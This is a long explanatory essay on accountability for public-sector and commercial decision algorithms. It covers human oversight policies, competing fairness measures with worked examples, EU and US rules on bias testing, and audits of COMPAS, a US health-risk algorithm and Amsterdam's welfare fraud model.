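Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that most research gives little reason to expect such oversight to work. He thinks promising oversight also does harm by making flawed systems easier to adopt. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a second opinion. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green would hold the chief and the suppliers responsible, since they chose to put the system into use.

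Green also finds a contradiction in what courts and legislators ask of reviewers. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. He argues that the tool has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain if it is.

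Green's alternative applies to high-stakes government decisions and shifts the burden of proof to the agency, which must write a report justifying an algorithm before using it. Some uses are ruled out at the start. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must pass rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders must be able to inspect its code, training data and development. The tests must be stricter when the stakes are higher.

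| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

In the benefits office, checking whether a payslip is missing takes almost no discretion, but deciding whether a claimant had a good excuse for sending it late takes a lot. One claim can involve both, so the office would have to apply the table to each step of its procedure.

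The agency must also show that people and the algorithm can work together, if it plans to combine them. Green proposes quick experiments with members of the public, followed by laboratory tests with the professionals who would use the system. The agency may go ahead only if the results suggest that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that people can perform the oversight expected of them. Afterwards, it must keep monitoring the system, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group.

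The agency then publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. For state and federal agencies, he suggests adapting the US rulemaking process, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final rule responds to them. In Bovens's terms, the forum questions the actor before the system can harm anyone.

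All this assumes that people behave in the office roughly as they did in the laboratory, that the agency reports bad results honestly, and that the approving body understands the report and is willing to reject the system. Green's monitoring requirement helps with the first. The second seems weaker, because an agency that wants a system has a reason to design an easy trial, so an independent evaluator would be a sensible addition. Green describes meaningful public participation as an open challenge.

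Private companies need a different route, since no council votes on a bank's credit model. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) proposes codes of conduct, published statements of a system's impact on people, and protection for whistleblowers. She turns to industry because US legislators were then reluctant to act and companies know far more about their systems than outsiders do, though she does not oppose public regulation. Whistleblower protection seems the most promising of her proposals because it brings information to a forum that the company did not choose, whereas a company that writes its own code of conduct can also decide how strictly to enforce it.

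### Leave some decisions to people

Opponents of facial recognition and predictive policing often object to the purpose of the systems. Better accuracy would not satisfy them, since a more accurate surveillance system is more effective. A competent human reviewer could make matters worse by making the system look respectable. In 2021, 62 civil society organisations asked the European Commission to prohibit several uses of AI, including biometric mass surveillance. According to Green, the Commission's proposal for the AI Act banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, but classed most of the uses on the coalition's list as high-risk, which allows them with safeguards. The coalition had rejected that approach.

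Clyde observes that when people justify decisions to each other, they argue, try to persuade and expect a reply, and he thinks a decision gets its authority partly from this exchange. Until software can deliberate with people on their own terms, he writes, "automated decisions have no place in high-risk environments". Chatbots can now argue at length, so his condition needs to be more specific. A claimant's exchange with a chatbot would hardly count as deliberation unless her arguments could change the result and someone at the office would take responsibility for the answer.

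The objection to surveillance assumes that the harm comes from the use itself, not from errors that engineers could fix. Clyde's argument assumes that human officials listen, but a caseworker who sends out form letters does not. Anyone proposing a ban also has to consider how people decide without software. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that unstructured human judgement leaves the most room for bias. They cite an estimate that, with an algorithm's help, New York could in principle jail 42% fewer defendants before trial without increasing crime, and that Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most.

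Green points out that rejecting an algorithm does not mean keeping the current procedure, because an agency can reform it in other ways. This reply is fair only if the reform happens. A ban on algorithms in pretrial detention that left judges deciding as before could keep many people in jail unnecessarily. The alternative to live facial recognition in public places may simply be less surveillance, which makes the case for a ban stronger.

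### Do these duties cost too much or protect too little?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, accuses the AI Act of "overregulation and excessive demand on high-risk AI systems". In 2026 the EU postponed the deadlines for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for those built into products as safety components from August 2027 to August 2028. Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they mainly allow more time.

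Others doubt that new duties are needed. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission that the first step is to determine "whether algorithms are working the way their operators intended". If they are and still cause harm, it argued, existing laws prohibit racial discrimination and require due process in many fields. In *Whither Algorithmic Accountability*, the Niskanen Center sees "likely no need to impose new regulations" on unimportant decisions, but wants stronger assurance for highly consequential ones.

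There is little dispute about unimportant decisions. Green's duties apply only to high-stakes decisions, and *Beyond Explanation* also varies people's rights according to the stakes. The dispute concerns decisions about loans, jobs and benefits, where the appeal to operators' intentions is weak. Robodebt worked as intended, and a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Existing discrimination law does apply, but a claimant can hardly use it if the company has deleted the training data, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose record-keeping duties.

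*Beyond Explanation* adds that organisations gain from letting people test their systems, because they discover faults they would otherwise miss. A lender that turns away good customers has more to gain from this than a benefits office that saves money whenever it wrongly stops a payment, so the benefits office is unlikely to invite tests. Some safeguards are also expensive. Kroll and colleagues concede that fully verifying a program takes costly specialist work, although they expect the price to fall, and they want policymakers to weigh the cost of each level of assurance. Keeping the training data and recording the objective would be cheaper first steps.

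Clyde makes the opposite complaint, that a company can satisfy the law by setting up a review department without seriously reconsidering the technology. He says the result is a "compliance culture where harms are mitigated, but never halted", in which reviewers with little power take the blame. Green's answer is to require evidence that the safeguard works, and to let a public body refuse the system if the evidence is poor. But the reports he would require could also become mere paperwork. A reasonable test of the procedure is whether it ever stops an agency from using a system it wanted.

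### Where the views conflict and where they combine

Discretion is in tension with procedural regularity, because when a caseworker can override a score for reasons that are not in the file, nobody can reproduce the decision from the rule and the data. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the override remains visible, so investigators can see where human judgement came in. If the caseworker also records the reason, the office can allow exceptions and still check whether claimants in group B receive fewer of them.

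A sharper conflict concerns secrecy. Green wants the public to be able to examine an algorithm's code and training data before an agency adopts it, while Kroll and colleagues want accountability to work even when the rule must stay secret. For a fraud model, the office could show everything to auditors in confidence and give the public only commitments and proofs. Citizens would know that the office applied one rule to everyone, but would have to trust the auditors about whether the rule was good.

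Green's proposal can accommodate much of the other views. It begins by prohibiting some uses, relies on tests to establish whether an algorithm is trustworthy, and allows human oversight where experiments support it. But people who consider a use fundamentally unjust will not accept that a council's vote can make it legitimate, so the prohibitions have to bind the council too.

Human oversight can also be part of an institution's duties instead of a substitute for them. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. A caseworker who relies on a confident-looking score may stop asking colleagues for advice and lose some of the expertise he needs to judge the score. On this account, an office that wants good reviewers has to give them time to consult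 each other and a way to reach the supplier's engineers.

Even good evidence would not settle some disagreements. Suppose tests show that the benefits model makes similar errors in both groups, and a trial shows that caseworkers' overrides make the results slightly worse on average. Someone who cares mainly about measured outcomes would stop the overrides, while someone who cares about individual circumstances would keep them for claimants whose situations the form doesn't cover, and accept a few more errors elsewhere. The office could reduce the disagreement by allowing overrides only for facts the model could not consider, but it would still have to decide how many extra errors to accept in exchange for those exceptions.

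## How bias is measured and why the measures conflict

Green and the advocates of testing both want organisations to show that their systems treat groups fairly. Showing this requires someone to choose a measure of fairness, and *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, by Berk, Heidari and colleagues, distinguishes at least six kinds. The same model, tested on the same data, can look fair by one measure and biased by another.

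### Where bias gets in

The target managers set for a model can by itself put one group at a disadvantage. If people in group B often claim less than the law allows, perhaps because the benefits office prints its form in only one language, a model trained to find overpayments will not help them.

The notes on past claims, which engineers call labels, depend on caseworkers' judgement. Suppose caseworkers used to phone claimants from group A about a missing payslip, but recorded a wrong claim when a payslip was missing for someone in group B. The model will learn to give people in group B higher scores. An audit that relies on the same notes will miss the problem, because it will count those claims as truly wrong.

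Sampling can distort the data even if every note is accurate. Suppose 10% of claims in each group are wrong, but caseworkers investigate a random 20% of claims from group A and 40% from group B. They will find errors in 2% of all A's claims and 4% of all B's. If the supplier treats uninvestigated claims as correct, group B will appear to have twice A's error rate.

A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic, as address changes might in the benefits office. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that refuses creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect redlining, US lenders' former practice of refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods. Deleting ethnicity from the records would not help much if they still included postcodes.

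The gap between groups also depends on the threshold, and can be wider at 60 than at 70. What happens after a flag matters at least as much as the threshold. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) analyses risk scores that lead to stricter penalties, but notes that a high score can also bring a benefit, as when US federal courts use scores to target efforts to reduce a person's risk of reoffending. If the benefits office phoned claimants to help them complete the form instead of stopping their payments, group B might welcome a high flag rate.

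### The measures and their formulas

To compare the measures, suppose that auditors know whether each claim is correct, which real auditors never do. In group A, 10% of the 8,000 claims are wrong. In group B, 20% of the 2,000 claims are wrong. The model flags 960 claims from A and 480 from B, and half of the flagged claims in each group are correct.

| | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Wrong claims not flagged | Correct claims not flagged |
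|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 480 | 480 | 320 | 6,720 |
| Group B | 240 | 240 | 160 | 1,360 |

The auditors can calculate four rates for each group from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | claims not flagged ÷ all claims | 88% | 76% |
| Precision | wrong claims flagged ÷ all claims flagged | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | wrong claims flagged ÷ all wrong claims | 60% | 60% |
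| False positive rate | correct claims flagged ÷ all correct claims | 6.7% | 15% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome, in this case payment without a check. The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, here 76% ÷ 88%, or 0.86.

A caseworker who opens a flagged file will care about precision, because it tells him how likely the claim is to be wrong. The model's precision is the same for each group. A claimant who filled in the form correctly will care about the false positive rate, and she is 2.25 times as likely to have her payment stopped if she belongs to group B.

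Calibration concerns the scores themselves. In Chouldechova's definition, a score is calibrated if it reflects the same likelihood in both groups. For every score s,

P(wrong | score = s, group A) = P(wrong | score = s, group B)

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version in which the score must also be the right probability. Of the claims that score 0.7 in each group, about 70% must be wrong.

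Precision can differ between groups even when scores are calibrated. Suppose that, in both groups, 40% of claims that score 75 are wrong and 70% of claims that score 95 are wrong. If two-thirds of group A's flagged claims score 75 and the rest score 95, precision in group A is 50%. If group B's flagged claims divide evenly between the two scores, precision in group B is 55%.

### Why equal precision produces unequal errors

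The gap in false positive rates follows from the other figures. Take a group of N claims, of which a share p is wrong. The model flags recall × p × N wrong claims. For each of those, it also flags (1 − precision)/precision correct ones, which is exactly one when precision is 50%. Dividing the number of correct claims flagged by the (1 − p) × N correct claims in the group gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

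For group A, this is 0.1/0.9 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%. For group B, it is 0.2/0.8 × 1 × 0.6, or 15%. Precision and recall are the same in both groups, so the whole gap comes from p/(1 − p), the odds that a claim is wrong.

Chouldechova used this formula to explain the dispute over COMPAS. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. If this share, p, differs between groups but precision is equal, then the false positive rate, the recall or both must also differ, whatever the threshold.

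To equalise its false positive rates, the benefits office would have to give up something else. It could flag fewer claims from group B at the same precision, but recall there would fall to 27%, and the model would catch about 107 wrong claims instead of 240. If the supplier improved the model for group B while keeping recall at 60%, precision there would have to rise to 69%. A flag would then be stronger evidence against someone from B than against someone from A, and caseworkers who noticed would have a reason to treat the two groups differently. The office could also equalise the rates without helping anyone in group B, by letting the model get worse for group A until it flagged 1,080 correct claims there instead of 480.

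Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general result about scores that doesn't depend on any threshold. They considered three conditions that all seem reasonable: scores are calibrated within each group, by their strict definition; wrong claims have the same average score in both groups; and correct claims also have the same average score in both groups. No scoring method can satisfy all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, the share p.

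A short calculation shows why. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of wrong claims in it. Let x be the average score of wrong claims and y the average score of correct ones. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

In group A, y has to be one-ninth of 1 − x, and in group B it has to be a quarter of 1 − x. Both can be true only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means that every wrong claim scores 1 and every correct claim scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conflict disappears. The simplest way to satisfy all the conditions is then to give everyone the same score, but that doesn't help a caseworker distinguish wrong claims from correct ones.

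The theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so the office can't avoid it by switching the model off. It matters less in practice when the base rates are close. If 11% of group B's claims were wrong instead of 20%, the same precision and recall would give B a false positive rate of 7.4%, against 6.7% for group A, a difference few claimants would notice.

### Choosing between the measures

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan do not say which condition to drop, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. But she shows how to connect error rates to their effects on people. If a high score brings a heavier penalty, the groups' average penalties differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in their rates of high scores. For example, if a flag delays payment by six weeks, and 15% of correct claims are flagged in group B and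 6.7% in group A, people with correct claims wait on average about half a week longer in group B, because 6 × (15% − 6.7%) ≈ 0.5.

This makes the false positive rate the best main measure for the benefits office, since a stopped payment harms people who have done nothing wrong. If a flag brought extra help, recall would matter more, because the people the model missed would lose out. Another option is to require equal flag rates across groups, a standard called statistical parity. Chouldechova thinks it suits employment and admissions but is hard to justify for predicting reoffending. It would also be hard to justify in the benefits office if wrong claims really are twice as common in group B.

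The office could also keep paying a flagged claim while a caseworker checks it. This would not change any measure of the model, so the false positive rates would stay at 6.7% and 15%, but a false positive would do much less damage.

### When a difference has an innocent cause

Bias is a difference in outcomes without a good justification, so auditors have to decide which differences between claims to adjust for. Suppose that 1,000 claims from group A and 750 from group B lack a payslip, and that in both groups the model flags 54% of these claims and 6% of the rest. This produces the 960 and 480 flags in the example, but the gap in flag rates disappears when the auditors compare claims with the same paperwork.

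The office can reasonably defend the model if a missing payslip is strong evidence of a wrong claim. But if many people in group B work for small firms that never issue payslips, the model penalises them for their employers' practices.

Ferrara proposes a way to make such comparisons when the auditor cannot see inside a system that ranks people. The method uses the permitted inputs to predict both the ranking and the protected characteristic, removes what they can predict from each, and tests whether the remainders are related. The auditor needs only the inputs, the ranking and each person's group. Someone still has to decide which inputs are permitted, and that decision can determine the result.

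Opposite biases can also cancel out. A model might add points to people in group B for changing address and deduct points for something else, leaving the groups with equal flag rates. To detect this, Ferrara would train a second model to predict each person's group from how much each input contributed to their score, calculated as in SHAP. If the predictions beat chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. The test is good at revealing proxies, but the predictions would also beat chance in the payslip example because more claims from B lack a payslip, so a positive result is more useful as a reason to investigate than as proof of bias.

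### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, federal agencies generally take it as evidence of adverse impact if the selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact has to show that the procedure is related to the job and necessary for the business.

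The four-fifths rule covers the selection of employees, but auditors could also apply it to the benefits office. If they compare the share of claims paid in each group, the impact ratio is 0.86 and the model passes, because the threshold is 0.8. But the model flags 12% of claims from group A and 24% from group B, so comparing flags gives a ratio of 0.5, which fails.

When bad outcomes are rare, a test based on good outcomes will miss large differences. If a model flagged 1% of group A and 20% of group B, the rates of good outcomes would be 99% and 80%, and the ratio of 0.81 would still pass the four-fifths rule. In hiring, the good outcome is usually the rare one, because most applicants are rejected. An employer that hires 3% of men and 2% of women has a ratio of 0.67, even though its rejection rates of 97% and 98% are almost the same. Auditors who use the rule outside hiring should therefore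 calculate the ratio for both outcomes.

The four-fifths rule is easy to apply because an auditor doesn't need to know which decisions were correct. A list of applicants, their groups and the results is enough to do the check in an afternoon. But because the rule doesn't take into account whether decisions were correct, it cannot distinguish a model that flags correct claims from one that flags incorrect ones.

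The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain the rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Withdrawing them would not change the discrimination statutes, but employers would lose a familiar benchmark.

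### How many cases a test needs

With few cases, a difference between groups may be due to chance. For a rate r measured on n cases, the usual 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

The benefits office had 1,600 correct claims from group B, so the margin of error around the 15% false positive rate is less than 2 points. If the auditors had only 100 such claims, the margin would be about 7 points, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 8% and 22%. The lower end of that range is close to group A's 6.7%.

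Fixed cut-offs such as the four-fifths rule ignore sampling uncertainty. A firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women fails the rule, but would pass if it hired one more woman. A firm that hires 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women passes because the women's rate is 84% of the men's, although chance could hardly explain an 8-point gap in groups that large. Ferrara finds both kinds of mistake in standard audits and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size.

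For large groups, Ferrara uses the Wald test, which divides the difference between two rates by its standard error (how much the difference would typically vary by chance). In the benefits example, the 8.3-point gap is nearly nine standard errors, and the conventional cut-off is about two. With one-sixteenth as many claims, the same gap would be only 2.2 standard errors. For small groups, Ferrara uses Bayesian methods, which show the uncertainty as a range of possible values, some more probable than others. The framework also calculates the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size.

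Every bias audit should include that last figure. Auditors often want to look at combinations of characteristics, such as women over 60 in group B, but each added characteristic leaves fewer cases to compare. A finding of "no significant difference" means little if the group was too small to reveal one. Testing many combinations also produces false positives, because about one in twenty will cross the 5% significance level by chance even if the system is fair.

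### Errors that nobody investigates

So far the auditors have known which of the 10,000 claims were wrong. A real office would never learn about the 320 wrong claims from A and 160 from B that the model missed. It could calculate precision, but not recall or the false positive rate, because it wouldn't know how many claims in each group were wrong or correct in total.

Treating every unflagged claim as correct makes the model look better than it is. Recall appears to be 100% in both groups because the missed claims are counted as correct. The false positive rates come out at 6.4% and 13.6%, slightly below the true rates for both groups. If the supplier retrains the model on these records, the model will learn to classify claims like the missed ones as safe.

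The obvious remedy is to investigate some unflagged claims at random. A sample of 500 from each group should find about 23 wrong claims in A and 53 in B. From the B sample, the office could estimate that it had missed about 160 wrong claims in that group, give or take 34, which would put recall for B between roughly 55% and 66%. Random checks burden people who have given no cause for suspicion, but the office selects claims from both groups by a known rule and can pay the claimants while it checks.

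Lenders and employers face a harder version of the problem because they don't see how the people they reject would have done. To find out, they would have to accept a few borderline applicants at random, which is reasonable only where a mistake would do little harm. If prejudiced caseworkers judge claims from group B more harshly, the new labels will also be biased, even when the claims are sampled at random.

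### Testing without group data

Many organisations do not record ethnicity or religion, so they cannot calculate any of these measures for the groups most likely to suffer discrimination. The office could ask claimants to volunteer the information, but some will refuse, particularly if they distrust the office, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

The office could also guess people's groups from their names and addresses. Errors in the guesses tend to hide differences between groups. If the office assigned a random tenth of each group to the wrong group, the measured false positive rates would be 6.9% and 12.2%. The measured gap would shrink from 8.3 percentage points to 5.3, although the model had not changed.

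US regulators are about to have less group data. For six decades, the EEOC looked for signs of discrimination in the demographic reports that companies had to file about their workers. Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, reports that the commission has voted 2–1 to end the collection. While the commission was considering the proposal, Commissioner Kotagal defended the data as a way to detect disparate impact, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Disparate impact is a disproportionate effect on one group from a rule that looks neutral. The reports could not prove that a hiring program was biased, because they counted workers and not rejected applicants, but they could help investigators decide which employers to examine more closely.

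### What EU law allows

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. An organisation needs a specific legal ground to process them, which makes it harder to compare ethnic groups. Sex and age are not special categories, so the office can compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules.

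Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally gave a legal ground for bias testing only to providers of high-risk systems. Van Bekkum (2024) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that Article 10 obliges those providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for bias and take corrective measures. Deployers had no equivalent permission to test for bias, even though they choose thresholds and decide what happens after a system flags a case. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced Article 10(5) with a wider Article 4a. According to the regulation's preamble, deployers can cause bias too, and bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk category. The permission is also meant to apply before the high-risk requirements do, so that providers can prepare.

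Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, providers of high-risk systems may use special categories of data as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, may do so only for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All of them have to meet the following conditions:

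- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonymisation protect it.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
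- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The benefits office, as a deployer, can therefore test its flags by ethnic group if it can show that nothing less intrusive would work. Article 4a doesn't require the office to run this test or claimants to disclose their ethnicity. An office that uses a Robodebt-style formula cannot rely on the article, because the Act does not cover such software.

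Two of the conditions make accountability harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop the office from sending ethnicity records to its supplier or an outside auditor. The office would have to run the test itself and share only the totals. The duty to delete the data protects claimants, but a tribunal may then be unable to repeat the test a year later. Keeping anonymous counts by group, like those in the first table above, would solve part of the problem.

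The restrictions on such processing are deliberate. In January 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies recommended that it remain strictly necessary, clearly defined in scope and subject to robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. People whose ethnicity has been used against them have good reason to worry about a government office that collects it. But if the office never collects it, they cannot prove that the model treats them worse. Article 4a is a sensible compromise between these risks, but because it only permits the processing, it will do little for groups affected by systems whose deployers prefer not to look for bias.

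### Injustice that the measures miss

All these measures take the claims as given. Ferrara objects that conventional fairness research treats people as isolated data points, although their opportunities depend on networks and hierarchies that already reflect past inequality. A navigation system might optimise traffic for a whole city but ruin the shops in one neighbourhood by sending everyone around it, and comparing errors between individual drivers would not reveal that harm.

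A similar critic of the benefits office would ask why twice as many claims from group B are wrong. Perhaps people in that group more often have several short-term jobs, and the rules on irregular earnings are so complicated that honest claimants make mistakes. Equal false positive rates would not change those rules, so the office could pass every audit and still demand repayments from people the rules had confused.

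The critic is right about this, but it is a reason to measure more, because the point about irregular earnings itself compares groups. Without records by group, the office could deny it. Ferrara also supports measurement, and combines better statistical tests with methods designed for networks and rankings. Someone whose correct claim the office has stopped still needs the money this week, whatever makes claims from B more likely to be wrong.

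Simpler rules could also ease the mathematical conflict. If they reduced the share of wrong claims in group B to 10%, a model with the same precision and recall would have a false positive rate of 6.7% in both groups.

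## What bias audits have found in systems in use

The auditors in the benefits example had every figure they needed. Auditors of real systems have to obtain the records, find out what happened to the people in them, and persuade someone to act on the result. Accountability can rest on testing only if all three are possible, and auditors have often managed just the first two.

### COMPAS and its unequal errors

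Florida's strong open-records laws allowed ProPublica to test COMPAS, the tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, in 2016 without the cooperation of its developer, Northpointe. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the Broward County Sheriff's Office and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and found errors in just under 4% of a sample of 400 cases.

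The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated a medium or high score (5 or more out of 10) as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. The table shows their results for the Black and white defendants they could follow for long enough.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
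| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **Share of reoffenders scored low** | 28% | 48% |
| **Precision** | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a criminal justice risk scoring system, found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. ProPublica reported that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the analysis and the claims based on it. Northpointe disclosed that its formula included education and employment, but it declined to share its calculations because they were proprietary, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*.

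The last row of ProPublica's results contains the best defence of COMPAS. Among people with a medium or high score, nearly the same share were rearrested in both groups, and Chouldechova's formula shows that unequal error rates then follow from unequal rates of rearrest. The audit therefore showed that error rates differed between the groups, but not whether the difference was unfair. However, Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to hold before trial, so the false positive rate deserves more weight than precision, as it did in the benefits office.

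The audit also contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that among people the county had screened too recently for a full two-year follow-up, ProPublica had kept some who reoffended but dropped those who had not been rearrested. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%, so the precision figures in the table are too high. The false positive rates barely change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. Barenstein found the mistake by going through ProPublica's dataset, but nobody outside Northpointe could check the company's calculations in the same way.

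In a less well-known result, 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men rated high risk. A judge who interpreted the same score in the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women that could have reduced this problem, but Broward County did not use it.

A defendant could have learned from an explanation which of her answers had raised her score, but ProPublica needed thousands of files and records of arrests over the following two years to find the unequal errors. The publicity had little immediate effect. In July 2016, two months after the story, the decision in *State v. Loomis* let judges continue using the scores.

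### A health programme that measured need by cost

Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that the software automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was at or above the 97th percentile, and referred those from the 55th to the 96th to their doctors, who could recommend them. The software's inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

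The researchers had roughly 100,000 yearly patient records, which included both health information and scores. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 26% more chronic illnesses. Their future costs, however, were almost the same as those of white patients with the same score.

This second comparison revealed the flaw. The developer had trained the software to predict cost as a stand-in for need. The choice had some basis, since sicker people generally cost more, and the software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But Black patients receive less treatment than equally sick white patients, so they cost less.

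The software would have passed an audit that used the developer's own target. The researchers found the bias because they had a separate measure of what the programme was supposed to address. The benefits office could run a comparable test by having an independent team re-examine a sample of claims instead of trusting the caseworkers' notes.

Even a perfect explanation of her score would not have revealed the bias to a Black patient. Her doctor could have told her that low spending on her care in the previous year had reduced her score, but that would have given her no reason to suspect that spending was higher for a white patient with the same illnesses.

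Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the target to a combination of predicted cost and predicted chronic conditions. This cut the bias by 84% according to HealthExec, or 86% according to Chicago Booth. The researchers continued to work with the manufacturer without pay.

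This audit did more to improve a system than the others described here. It helped that the developer could keep the data and the training method and change only what the software predicted. But the repair depended on the company's goodwill. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* points out that the study named neither the algorithm nor its developer, and that eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment. A patient who read about the bias could not find out whether her hospital had used the software, or whom to ask for a reassessment.

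### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

In 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal broke, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to choose which welfare applications investigators should examine. Caseworkers made that choice by hand. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

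The city followed most of the advice that Rudin and the advocates of testing would give. It chose a model that people can read, with 15 inputs, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then checked the results by group. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later ran its own tests, described in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The results for the first version of the model depended heavily on the measure used.

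| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. On that measure, the rate for non-Dutch applicants was about 1.3 times the rate for Dutch applicants. Their false positive rate was 1.7 times as high. The gaps differ because the city's measure divides wrongful flags by all applicants in a group, while the false positive rate divides them only by those whose applications needed no investigation. The figures imply that such applicants made up only 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data, compared with 53% of the Dutch. Dutch applicants did worse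 on the last measure.

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the engineers trained the model with more weight on past cases where Western applicants had needed investigation or non-Western applicants had not, and less weight on the opposite cases. The gap between the two groups almost vanished. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications.

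| Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged? | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Men, little changed |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In the pilot, the model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, without getting better at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags, but a threshold that was too low would not explain why the bias changed direction.

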